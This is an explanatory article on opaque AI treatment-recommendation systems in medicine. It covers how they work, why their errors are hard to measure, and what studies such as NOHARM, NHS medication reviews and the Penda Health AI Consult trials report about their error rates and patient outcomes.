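# Explaining and answering for opaque AI treatment recommendations in medicine

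## What an AI treatment recommendation is and what makes it opaque

An AI treatment recommendation is a computer system's proposal for the care of a particular patient, such as a drug, a dose, a test or a referral. It differs from a diagnosis, which names what is wrong, and from a risk score, which estimates how likely an outcome is. Doctors have had similar software, called "clinical decision support", for decades. Many of the newer systems, however, are opaque, or "black boxes", meaning that users cannot determine why the system gave a particular output, because it is too complex to follow, because its maker keeps the workings secret, or both.

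Suppose a woman sees her doctor about pain when urinating. He types a short history into an AI tool, which recommends nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic, 100 mg by mouth twice a day for five days. A different antibiotic worked for her last year, so she asks why she should take this one. He may have a good answer from his own training. He may also notice that he agreed with the recommendation because it looked right, and that nothing on the screen gives him a reason he could vouch for. The prescription comes from a test case in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), whose cases were built from written consultations between generalist doctors and specialists.

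### How many physicians use these tools

AI use is widespread among physicians in the United States. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of 1,692 physicians named at least one use of AI in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023, though the list of uses also grew a little, so the years are not exactly comparable. The survey's headline figure, 81% for "awareness or use", is a less useful measure because it includes the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. Much of the reported use is paperwork. Among the common uses, the closest to treatment advice is summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Help with diagnosis stands at 17%.

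Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital analysed two and a half years of queries to OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, monthly active users, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that the data cover 556,200 physicians, and that 33.1% of physicians' queries were about treatment and management and 13.9% about diagnosis. About 70% of surgeons' queries were about non-surgical topics, so many of these questions come from doctors working outside the field they know best.

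Three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data. Even so, the study is a better guide than the company's claim to reach 65% of US physicians, which Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026) describes as self-declared. A query about treatment does not show that anyone followed a recommendation, and the researchers did not measure patient outcomes.

### How a system arrives at a recommendation

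In the oldest method, specialists write rules that pair conditions with an action, and the software checks the patient's record against them. For the woman above, a rule might propose nitrofurantoin if the patient is an adult with symptoms of a bladder infection, no fever, adequate kidney function and no recorded allergy. Anyone who can read the rule can follow every step from input to output, which makes this an interpretable model. However, it covers only the situations its writers foresaw.

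Other systems predict outcomes. For each candidate treatment *t*, a statistical model estimates the probability of a good result for a patient with characteristics *x*, written P(good result | *x*, *t*), and the software ranks the treatments by that probability. Somebody has to decide what counts as a good result. If the estimate is 0.91 for nitrofurantoin and 0.84 for last year's drug, nitrofurantoin ranks first. The ranking looks the same on the screen whether the model is a short formula that a doctor could work through on paper or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, discusses an example from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system ranks the options for a patient with breast cancer. The system puts removal of both breasts first and lists the expected side effects,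 but her doctor cannot tell from the list why that option ranked above the others.

Reinforcement learning suits treatment that a team adjusts repeatedly, such as fluids and blood-pressure drugs in intensive care. Developers divide past patient records into time steps. Each step contains the patient's state *s* (pulse, blood results and so on) and the action *a* that the doctors took. The record ends with a reward, for example +1 if the patient survived and −1 if not. The algorithm uses many such records to estimate Q(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and then choosing the best action at every later step. The system recommends the action with the highest Q. If it learns only from past records, without trying doses itself, its estimates are least reliable for doses that doctors seldom gave.

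Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, instead produce text one fragment at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of the question and the answer so far. They learn which continuations are likely from an enormous body of text, and their developers then train them further towards answers that people rate as good. Developers don't build in a step that calculates a patient's chances under each drug. The advice can still be sound, because the training text contains a great deal of medicine. Clinicians use general chatbots for such advice. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI*, for example, describes a clinician typing a brief history into one to confirm that a management plan is sound.

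With retrieval, the software searches journals and guidelines for passages and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes an answer that links to them. OpenEvidence works this way, and some of the doctors quoted in Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors* routinely check the cited studies before acting. The links help because a doctor can check whether a guideline supports nitrofurantoin for a patient like his. But he still cannot see why the model used one passage and not another, or whether it would have given the same advice without any passages.

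### The outcome nobody observes

Doctors can usually check a diagnosis later. If software predicts a bacterial infection, a urine culture can confirm or refute it, and the result does not depend on the prediction. Treatment recommendations lack this kind of check. The doctor wants to know how a patient's outcome under treatment A would differ from the same patient's outcome under treatment B. Once the patient has taken A, the record contains the outcome under A, but the outcome under B never happens.

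One patient's result is weak evidence of whether the recommendation was right. If the woman takes nitrofurantoin and feels well in three days, the drug may have cured her, but the infection may have been clearing by itself, or last year's antibiotic might have worked in two days. If she doesn't improve, the other drug might not have helped either.

Comparing groups of patients can reveal treatment effects that a single patient cannot, provided the groups are comparable. A randomised trial makes them comparable by assigning treatments at random, so the difference between the groups estimates the average of Y(A) − Y(B). In ordinary hospital records, the groups may not be comparable, because doctors choose treatments for reasons such as how ill a patient is, and the comparison can then be badly misleading. For example, doctors might give a strong drug to 80 severely ill and 20 mildly ill patients,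 and a standard drug to 20 severely ill and 80 mildly ill patients.

| | Severely ill: survived | Mildly ill: survived | All: survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong drug | 48 of 80 (60%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 67 of 100 |
| Standard drug | 10 of 20 (50%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | 82 of 100 |

The strong drug does better in both groups but looks 15 points worse overall, because doctors gave it more often to the sicker patients. A model can correct for this if its data include how ill each patient was. If the doctors judged severity by eye and didn't record it, the model can't make the correction from the records alone, and it may recommend the worse drug with high confidence.

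The same gap limits how anyone can test a finished system on old records. Comparing its recommendations with what doctors did measures how closely it resembles those doctors, who may have been wrong. Patient outcomes are informative mainly when the doctors happened to choose the treatment the system would have proposed. In reinforcement learning, their choices have to match over a whole course of treatment. If the doctors and the system agree half the time at each of ten decisions, they agree on all ten for about one patient in a thousand.

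Researchers often use expert opinion instead. Wu and colleagues had 29 physicians rate how far the benefit of 4,249 possible actions outweighed the harm. Each action received three ratings, and the raters mostly agreed. Expert opinion is a sensible substitute, and probably the best one available for many questions. But it records what specialists expect to help, and specialists who trained on the same guidelines can make the same mistake.

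### Where opacity comes from

Opacity has several sources that call for different remedies. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* distinguishes trade secrecy, the inability of lay people to understand programming, and the complexity of the algorithms. Better regulation and education can reduce the first two, but complexity is inherent in the method.

Disclosure removes opacity that comes from secrecy. If a company sells a set of dosing rules but hides them, they are a black box to the doctor only until the company publishes them. Disclosure does little for a doctor who cannot understand what the company publishes; he needs teaching, or a colleague who can interpret it for him. It also does little to explain a large neural network. Even if the company published all the millions of numbers inside the model, its own engineers would still be unable to say why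 those numbers yield nitrofurantoin for this woman.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) draws on the computer scientist Anders Søgaard to divide this last difficulty into training opacity and inference opacity. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the data produced the model's internal numbers, partly because small changes in the data, even in their order, can change the result. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. The paper links inference opacity to the model's size, since the model has more parts than a person can hold in mind at once. A doctor treating a patient mostly runs into inference opacity.

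Disclosure is still worth demanding from the makers of complex systems, because much of what a doctor needs to know can be disclosed without explaining the network's inner workings. This includes which patients the system learned from, how it performed in tests, and what its labels mean. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of models that predict acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function, which found 44 different definitions of the condition. Even "patient weight" could mean a measured weight, an estimate, or an ideal weight for someone of that age and sex. A doctor who does not know which definition the developers used cannot tell what the output means for treatment, even if the model is simple. Developers can solve this problem by publishing their definitions.

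### Explanation, justification and accountability

The woman's question, "why this one?", has at least three answers, which people often confuse. The doctor could explain how the system works by saying that it searches guidelines and writes a summary. That may be true, but it would be equally true if the screen showed a different drug. He could explain this one output by naming what in her record led the system to recommend nitrofurantoin instead of last year's antibiotic. Such an explanation is faithful if it states what actually determined the output, but whether current techniques can provide that is disputed. Or he could justify the action by giving her good grounds for taking the drug, which is what patients mostly need.

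A recommendation can be justified without an explanation. Pierce and colleagues recall that citrus fruit protected sailors from scurvy long before anyone knew how, and that doctors prescribed aspirin based on its results. A ship's surgeon could justify handing out lemons because sailors who ate them recovered. Citing Véliz and colleagues, Pierce and colleagues add that the comparison has limits. Aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as new data come in, so old evidence of success may describe a system that no longer exists. The central dispute over opaque systems in medicine is how far good test results can substitute for understanding.

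A recommendation can also be fully explained but unjustified. Suppose the hand-written rule proposed nitrofurantoin because the record showed healthy kidneys, but the kidney test was four years old. The explanation would be complete and faithful, but the prescription would be unjustified because nobody has checked whether the patient's kidneys have since failed, which would make the drug a poor choice. Hatherley and colleagues report that critics of AI explanations make this point more generally, arguing that showing how a model reached an output does not show that the user ought to accept it.

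Justifying a treatment recommendation also requires knowing what the patient values, which no statistical output contains. Holm describes a patient, Hannah, who might reject a treatment because it would end an activity she finds very important, or because her religion excludes it. The right choice for her depends on these values as well as on what tends to work, so a system can get every probability right and still rank the wrong option first.

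Accountability here means a duty to give reasons for an action, to accept the consequences if it was wrong, and to put things right. Only people and organisations can hold this duty, because software has no licence to lose and no money to pay compensation. The doctor who accepted the recommendation, the hospital that put the system into use (the deployer), and the company that built it may all be accountable for the same prescription.

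Opacity most obviously makes it harder to give reasons. A doctor who cannot say why the system proposed a drug can still accept blame for prescribing it and treat the harm. But putting things right also includes protecting the next patient, and a hospital that cannot find out why an output was wrong does not know who else received the same error. Holm assigns the duty to justify mainly to clinicians, since they select the evidence and discuss it with the patient, and adds that they should then have the means to carry it out. Physicians seem aware of their exposure to liability. When the American Medical Association asked them to rank seven regulatory actions that would make them more willing to trust and adopt AI, they ranked clear rules on liability first.

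## Establishing how often the recommendations are wrong

A doctor who cannot find out why a system proposed a drug can still ask how often its proposals are wrong. If they are rarely wrong for patients like the woman with the bladder infection, he can tell her so without knowing how the system works. However, no system has a single error rate. Researchers testing broadly similar software have reported errors in 3% to more than half of cases, and much of this variation comes from differences in what they counted.

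### What an error rate counts

Suppose specialists agree that the woman needs a urine test, an antibiotic and advice about when to come back, but the system recommends only the test and the antibiotic. Neither recommendation is wrong, so the error rate per recommendation is 0%. Counted per necessary action, the error rate is 33%, because one of the three is missing. Counted per patient, it is 100%, because the only patient got an incomplete plan.

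The missing advice is an error of omission, a failure to recommend something that should be done. If the system had also proposed an opioid for her pain, that would be an error of commission, a recommendation of something that should not be done. Reviewers who check only the recommendations on the screen will catch errors of commission but overlook many omissions. To count omissions properly, someone first has to write down what a good plan contains.

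The error rate also depends on who judges the recommendations and how serious a mistake must be to count. A specialist who reads the notes may approve a plan that a doctor who examined the patient would reject. Testing the system alone may give a very different result from testing the clinicians who use it, because clinicians reject some good advice and accept some bad advice. Recalls and incident reports can't supply a rate, since they include only the failures that somebody noticed and reported. Whether a given rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. A system that is wrong in 10% of cases is a poor substitute for a specialist who is wrong in 2%, but it may be a good one for a clinic that has no doctor.

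### Harmful advice and missing advice

Wu and colleagues designed NOHARM, a public test of medical advice, to count both kinds of error. They took 100 questions that generalist doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details to keep the patients anonymous. They also made ten variants of each case by altering details that specialists agreed should not affect the advice, for instance by adding to the patient's medical history.

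For each case, eight language models proposed good and bad actions, and physicians merged the duplicates and checked the rest. This produced an answer key with about 42 possible actions per case, which three physicians rated from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 to 9 means that a doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 1 to 3 means that a doctor should not take it, so recommending it is an error of commission. Ratings of 4 to 6 count as uncertain. Omitting a 9 or recommending a 1 could cause severe harm, an 8 or a 2 moderate harm, and a 7 or a 3 mild harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, and as moderate if one of them disagreed.

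A language model then compares each system's written answer with the key. Its verdicts agreed with physicians' verdicts about as well as physicians agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.80 versus 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

In the July 2026 version of the study, Wu and colleagues report results for 20 notable language models and four clinical tools that retrieve medical literature before answering. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any system's advice. The four retrieval tools had the lowest error rates, and the differences among them were not statistically significant.

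Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and a doctor will not find them by checking each recommendation before acting on it.

One NOHARM case illustrates an error of commission. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her next dose was due in two weeks, and she wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving her drugs to dampen the reaction and then going ahead with a slower infusion. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one, but a doctor outside the field might well see it as a sensible compromise with the patient's wishes.

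Wu and colleagues warn against taking the percentages as rates of harm in real clinics. Their strict scoring often counts an action as omitted when the answer implies it without stating it. Many omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a competent doctor might add unprompted. They suggest that the fault for some of these may lie less with the system than with a clinician who treats its answer as a complete consultation. The cases are also harder than average, because a generalist had found each one puzzling enough to ask a specialist, so the rates may not apply to a straightforward bladder infection. But strict scoring can't easily explain the more than eightfold gap between the best and worst systems, because it applies to all of them alike. The length of the answers can't easily explain the gap either, because a penalty for long answers left the ranking nearly unchanged.

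The variants test whether a system gives the same quality of advice when irrelevant details change. Every system did worse on them, though the retrieval tools declined less than the general models. Part of this decline may be chance, because the researchers tracked each system's worst score as they added variants, and a worst score can only fall or stay level with more attempts. Language models' answers also vary somewhat when the input is identical. Whatever the cause, a doctor who gets a good answer once can't be sure of getting another when asking the same question again.

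Results also depend on how a doctor asks. When the researchers told the systems to be complete, the general models improved but the retrieval tools got worse, probably because the tools' makers had already tuned the instructions. The products also scored lower when people typed cases in by hand than in automated tests, though the two rounds took place some weeks apart.

### Finding the problem and choosing the remedy

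A medication review requires finding the problem in a long record, whereas in NOHARM a doctor has already noticed the problem and put it into a question. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on this task with real patient records from Cheshire and Merseyside in north-west England. The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. It read each record, listed any medication problems and proposed a remedy. An experienced clinician reviewed its output for 277 patients.

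By the usual measures, the system did very well. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with a problem whom it flagged, was 100% (206 of 206). Its specificity, the share of patients without a problem whom it left alone, was 83.1% (59 of 71). But a system can flag the right patient for the wrong reason, or find the right problem and propose the wrong remedy. The researchers therefore graded it at three levels:

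- Did it flag some issue in a patient who had one? It did in all 206.
- If so, did it identify all the issues correctly? It did in 121 of the 206, and was partly right in the other 85.
- If so, did it propose the right remedy? It did in 71 of the 121. The remedy was partly right in 46 and wrong in 4.

Including the 59 patients it correctly left alone, the system got everything right for 130 of 277 patients (46.9%). Even this figure overstates the system's ability, because leaving a healthy record alone is the easier task. Among the 206 patients who had a problem, it got everything right for 71, or about 34%.

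The share of patients who have a problem also affects how often alerts are wrong. The researchers deliberately picked many risky cases, so three-quarters of the patients had a problem, and 94.5% of those flagged had one. If only 100 patients in 1,000 had a problem, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the system would flag all 100 of them and 152 (16.9%) of the other 900. About 60% of its alerts would then be false.

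Normand and colleagues sorted the 178 failures they found into five patterns.

| What went wrong | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting with too little information | 51 | Advised withholding methotrexate because it interacted with a painkiller, although stopping it could bring back a serious illness and a specialist should have been consulted |
| Applying guidelines without adjusting for the patient | 49 | Advised restarting every heart drug that a frail 80-year-old woman had stopped nine months earlier |
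| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treated two strengths of ramipril as a duplicate, although together they made up the intended dose of 3.75 mg |
| Getting facts wrong | 25 | Misidentified the contents of a brand of heart medicine in three different ways for three patients |
| Choosing an unsafe route to the right goal | 23 | Advised stopping a contraceptive pill before discussing an alternative |

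Only 14% of the failures were factual. Automatic drug lookups might fix many of those, but not the non-factual failures. Because most failures weren't factual, doctors are also limited in what they can learn by following a link to a guideline, as users of retrieval tools often do. The guideline on heart drugs may match the system's claim exactly, but restarting the drugs may still be wrong for a frail 80-year-old woman.

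Some of these failures probably reflect the test's set-up. The instructions told the system to propose decisive actions and not to refer a patient to a specialist without stating what needed to happen, so it is not surprising that it often acted when it should have asked. The records contained only coded entries, without doctors' free-text notes, so they included little about a patient's goals. But the system still misread prescriptions for two strengths of the same drug, even though the instructions warned that doctors often combine strengths to reach a dose.

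Most of the failures were minor. A clinician judged that, if nobody had checked the advice, 48.3% of them would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One was potentially severe because the system advised stopping verapamil immediately and did not account for the drug's role in controlling the patient's heart rate.

The study's main weakness is that it relied on one reviewer, who saw the system's output before forming a view. A reviewer who starts from a list of problems may accept doubtful ones and is less likely to think of others, so the perfect sensitivity is suspect. To measure this bias, Normand and colleagues ran the system ten times on each patient. They estimated from its consistency that its accuracy in flagging patients should not exceed 87.8%, but it was 95.7% by the reviewer's verdicts. They treat the difference as the minimum effect of the bias, but the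 calculation doesn't support that, because accuracy can exceed consistency without any bias. For example, a system that is right nine times out of ten on every patient is 90% accurate, yet two of its runs agree only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The repeated runs are more useful as a warning about the system, since most patients received meaningfully different reviews from one run to the next.

The researchers could use only models that ran inside a secure data facility, and they got most of their results from one model. The other open models scored lower on an automated version of the test. A stronger model with access to drug references and full notes might do considerably better, so the study is better evidence of how such systems fail than of how often today's systems fail.

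### What assisted clinicians write down

Most systems' recommendations reach the patient through a clinician, so the error rate of the two together is often more relevant than the system's alone. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases: two without AI, two with a chat assistant running GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked.

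The researchers scored each plan on precision, the share of its recommendations that were appropriate, and recall, the share of appropriate actions that it contained. They gave mild errors a weight of 1, moderate errors 8 and severe errors 24. Suppose a case has one action whose omission could cause severe harm and two whose omission could cause mild harm. A plan with only the first action has a recall of 24/26, or 92%, while a plan with only the other two has 2/26, or 8%. The final score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either is low. The researchers searched for weights that kept the ranking of models stable, so the weights do not measure how much worse a severe error is for a patient.

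Physicians with access to AI wrote better plans than those without, but the gain was modest and they still scored below leading models working alone. The transcripts show that this was because physicians often left out appropriate actions the assistant had proposed. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the assistant. This doesn't show that doctors should accept everything such an assistant proposes, because the score rewards complete written plans, a doctor may leave out an item that seems too obvious to write down, and no patient received any of these plans.

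Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult during patient visits. The tool runs GPT-4o in the background of the clinics' electronic records, reviews what the clinician enters and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must open a red alert before continuing. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and no medical degree. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinicians who had the tool with visits to clinicians who did not, nearly 40,000 in all. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to.

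Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The 13% is a relative reduction. Korom and colleagues report that the tool prevented one treatment error for about every 14 visits, or 7 per 100. Together, these figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%. A vendor could truthfully advertise "13% fewer treatment errors" even though, in this panel's judgement, clinicians using the tool still made treatment errors in about half of their visits.

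When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was not far above chance (a kappa of 0.22). Random disagreement usually makes a real difference look smaller, so it doesn't explain the improvement. But the result did depend on who rated the notes. When language models did so instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 19% or 22%, depending on the model. OpenAI, which makes both of those models and the one inside AI Consult, also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

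The benefit also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then coached its clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool, and showed clinicians how their response to alerts compared with that of their peers. The reduction then reached 13%. A hospital that buys the same software without the coaching may get the smaller effect.

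A more basic worry is that the physicians rated only notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, and fuller notes may look like better care even if the patient's treatment is no better. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model, and could then revise the plan. A physician at the clinic independently examined the same patient and provided the actual treatment. The physician later rated both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered many patients laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

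The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the patients after reading the comments, and nearly all of them found the comments helpful. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The laboratory results were also mixed. The advice led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but to add tests for urinary infection and anaemia that came back negative. It did not significantly increase the number of cases of these conditions they detected.

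The comments contained an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Recommendations on tests and prescriptions moved the plan away from the physician's about as often as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of all recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones.

The problem was partly that the model received no information about symptoms the health workers failed to ask about. When the researchers gave it the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. The study is a working paper from two clinics, and the physicians' plans can also be wrong. Still, the contrast between the two groups of judges is a good reason to put less trust in error rates based on notes alone, including the 13% from Nairobi.

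### What happens to patients

The best way to settle such doubts is to follow up with the patients. Korom and colleagues found that 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better eight days later, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a larger and stricter test of patient outcomes, a randomised trial of AI Consult in 16 Penda clinics in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and research staff telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis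 or a wrong prescription. Family physicians who did not know which group the patient was in decided which cases were failures.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. The raw odds of failure were therefore about 8% higher with AI, but the trial's main result is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, which means 23% lower odds with AI.

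The adjustment accounts for the clinic and the clinical officer. Judging from the trial's tables, the most likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but under 9% of the control group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group's and 13% of the control group's. If failures were more common at clinics with many patients in the AI group, for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is.

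The same problem made the strong drug look worse in hospital records. Randomisation did not prevent it here because the researchers randomised 103 clinicians, not thousands of individual patients. The estimate favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation.

The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it does not establish a benefit. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.55 to 1.08, or 45% lower odds to 8% higher. In absolute terms, that is between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. A benefit that large now looks unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible.

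The physicians who reviewed the notes again preferred the AI group's notes, including the treatment plans. Better plans may have made little difference to patients, most of whom would have recovered anyway. The notes may also have improved more than the care did, as in Kano. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

Agweyu and colleagues also asked physicians to review 1,000 of the tool's outputs that had triggered a red alert. The physicians judged 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 plainly so, 4.2% in total. This rate mainly measures errors of commission. Because the review covered only red alerts, it can't show how often the tool displayed a green tick when something was wrong. Clinicians followed the red-alert advice in full only 19.5% of the time and in part 57.3% of the time, so the trial measured the effect of advice that they often ignored or only partly followed.

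The researchers call the tool safe in the trial's summary. No serious event appeared to result from it, and 14 patients in the AI group died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 in the control group. But the researchers acknowledge that these numbers are too small to rule out rare harms. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions. They also describe their results as specific to one version of one model, GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested. Newer models may well give better advice, but that still wouldn't show how much patients gain from it.

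### Reading a quoted figure

These figures measure different things, so it would be a mistake to treat them as competing estimates of one error rate.

| Figure | What it counts | Who judged | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% to 24.6% (Wu and colleagues) | Cases in which following the system's plan exactly could cause severe harm | A language model, using physicians' ratings | Doing nothing: 37% |
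| 46.9% (Normand and colleagues) | Patients for whom the system got everything right | One clinician who had seen the output | Nothing |
| 13% fewer (Korom and colleagues) | Visits with a treatment error in the notes | Physicians reading the notes | Clinicians without the tool |
| Little or no improvement (Abaluck and colleagues) | Quality of care plans | Physicians who had examined the patients | The same health workers' plans before the advice |
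| 4.2% (Agweyu and colleagues) | Red-alert outputs that were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | Physicians reviewing the outputs | Nothing |
| 2.2% against 2.0%, adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (Agweyu and colleagues) | Patients whose treatment failed within 14 days | Physicians who did not know the patient's group | Clinicians without the tool |

A hospital or doctor can apply the same distinctions to a vendor who says that a product is "97% accurate":

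- 97% of what? A product can be right in 97% of its recommendations and still give a large share of patients a plan with something wrong in it.
- Does the figure include omissions, and who decided what a complete plan should contain?
- How serious did an error have to be to count? The vendor should give the numbers for mild and moderate harm as well as severe.
- Did the judges form their own view before they saw the output, and had any of them met the patients?
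- What share of the test patients had a problem to find? If it was much higher than in this clinic, more of the alerts here will be false.
- What would have happened without the product? For a relative figure such as "13% fewer errors", ask for the rates in both groups.
- Did the test use the version on sale, through the screen that doctors will use, with the kind of questions they type? How much did the answers change when testers repeated or reworded a question?
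- Has anyone compared patients' outcomes with and without the product, and how wide is the confidence interval?
- Who paid for the test, and who analysed the data?

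## Evidence on patients unlike those the system learned from

Even a carefully measured error rate is an average over the patients in the test. Suppose a system recommends the right treatment for 950 of 1,000 patients. It could be right for 882 of the 900 ordinary cases (98%) but only 68 of the 100 unusual ones (68%). A doctor who tells one of those 100 patients that the system is right 95% of the time would be overstating its accuracy for patients like her.

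A system's training population is the patients, records or texts it learned from. An atypical patient differs from that population in ways that affect which treatment is right. For a system that learned mostly from people with healthy kidneys, the woman with the bladder infection would be atypical if her kidneys were failing, but not if she had an unusual surname. The NHS medication reviews included a case of an atypical patient, a frail 80-year-old woman for whom the advice was to restart every heart drug. But single cases can't show whether a system does worse for a group of patients.

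### The AI Clinician and its critics

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors in intensive care treat it with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and adjust both every few hours. The best-known attempt to learn better doses from old records is the AI Clinician, which a team led from Imperial College London published in 2018. It used reinforcement learning to estimate the value of each possible dose. The team estimated that patients would do better under the resulting policy (a rule that gives a treatment for every patient state) than under their doctors' decisions.

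*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises a 2019 objection about the sickest patients. Many of them die whatever their doctors do, so the treatments they usually receive have low estimated values. A treatment that doctors rarely give may have a high estimated value by luck. Suppose 500 of 1,000 very ill patients survived on the usual dose and three of four survived on an unusual one. An algorithm that compares only the survival rates, 50% and 75%, will recommend the unusual dose on the evidence of four patients.

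In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, replied with further details of their work and maintained that the system had shown how to make useful recommendations from intensive care data. No doctor had treated patients by following the system, so outcomes could not settle the dispute directly. The claim that its policy was better relied on weighted importance sampling, a statistical method that researchers still use widely.

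### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

Weighted importance sampling looks for patients whose doctors happened to act as the AI would have acted. It counts them more heavily, to make up for similar patients whose doctors did something else. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate from the records how likely doctors were to give each treatment to a patient in a given state.
2. At each decision, take the treatment that the patient received. Divide the probability that the AI would choose it by the probability that doctors would choose it.
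3. Multiply these ratios over the whole course of treatment to get the patient's weight.
4. Multiply each patient's outcome by the weight, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the weights.

*Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the weight as *w* = ∏ π(*a*|*s*)/π_b(*a*|*s*), where π is the AI's policy and π_b is the doctors'. The estimated value of the AI's policy is Σ*wG*/Σ*w*, where *G* is a patient's outcome.

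Suppose the AI always picks a single treatment and each patient faces three decisions. If a patient's doctors departed from the AI's choice even once, the ratio at that decision is 0, so the patient's weight is also 0. This excludes all but three patients.

| Patient | Chance that doctors would make the AI's choice at each decision | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | Survived |
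| B | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | Died |
| C | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | Died |

Patient A gets a weight of 8 because only about one in eight such patients would receive the AI's choice all three times, so A also represents the other seven. The estimated survival rate under the AI's policy is 8/10, or 80%, even though two of the three patients died. If A had died too, the estimate would have been 0%.

The effective sample size measures how much an estimate depends on a few patients. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. For three patients with weights of 8, 1 and 1, that is (8 + 1 + 1)²/(64 + 1 + 1) = 100/66, so they count as about 1.5 equally weighted patients.

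The loss can be far greater in real studies. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) scored several policies on 500 patients. The effective sample size was 500 for the clinicians' own policy, which gives every patient a weight of 1, but between 1.0 and 2.1 for each of the others. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which examined drug treatment after a stroke, reports an effective sample size of 93.6 from 44,894 patients, or about 0.2%. A common rule of thumb is at least 10%. A hospital told only that a policy "was tested on 44,894 patients" will greatly overestimate the evidence.

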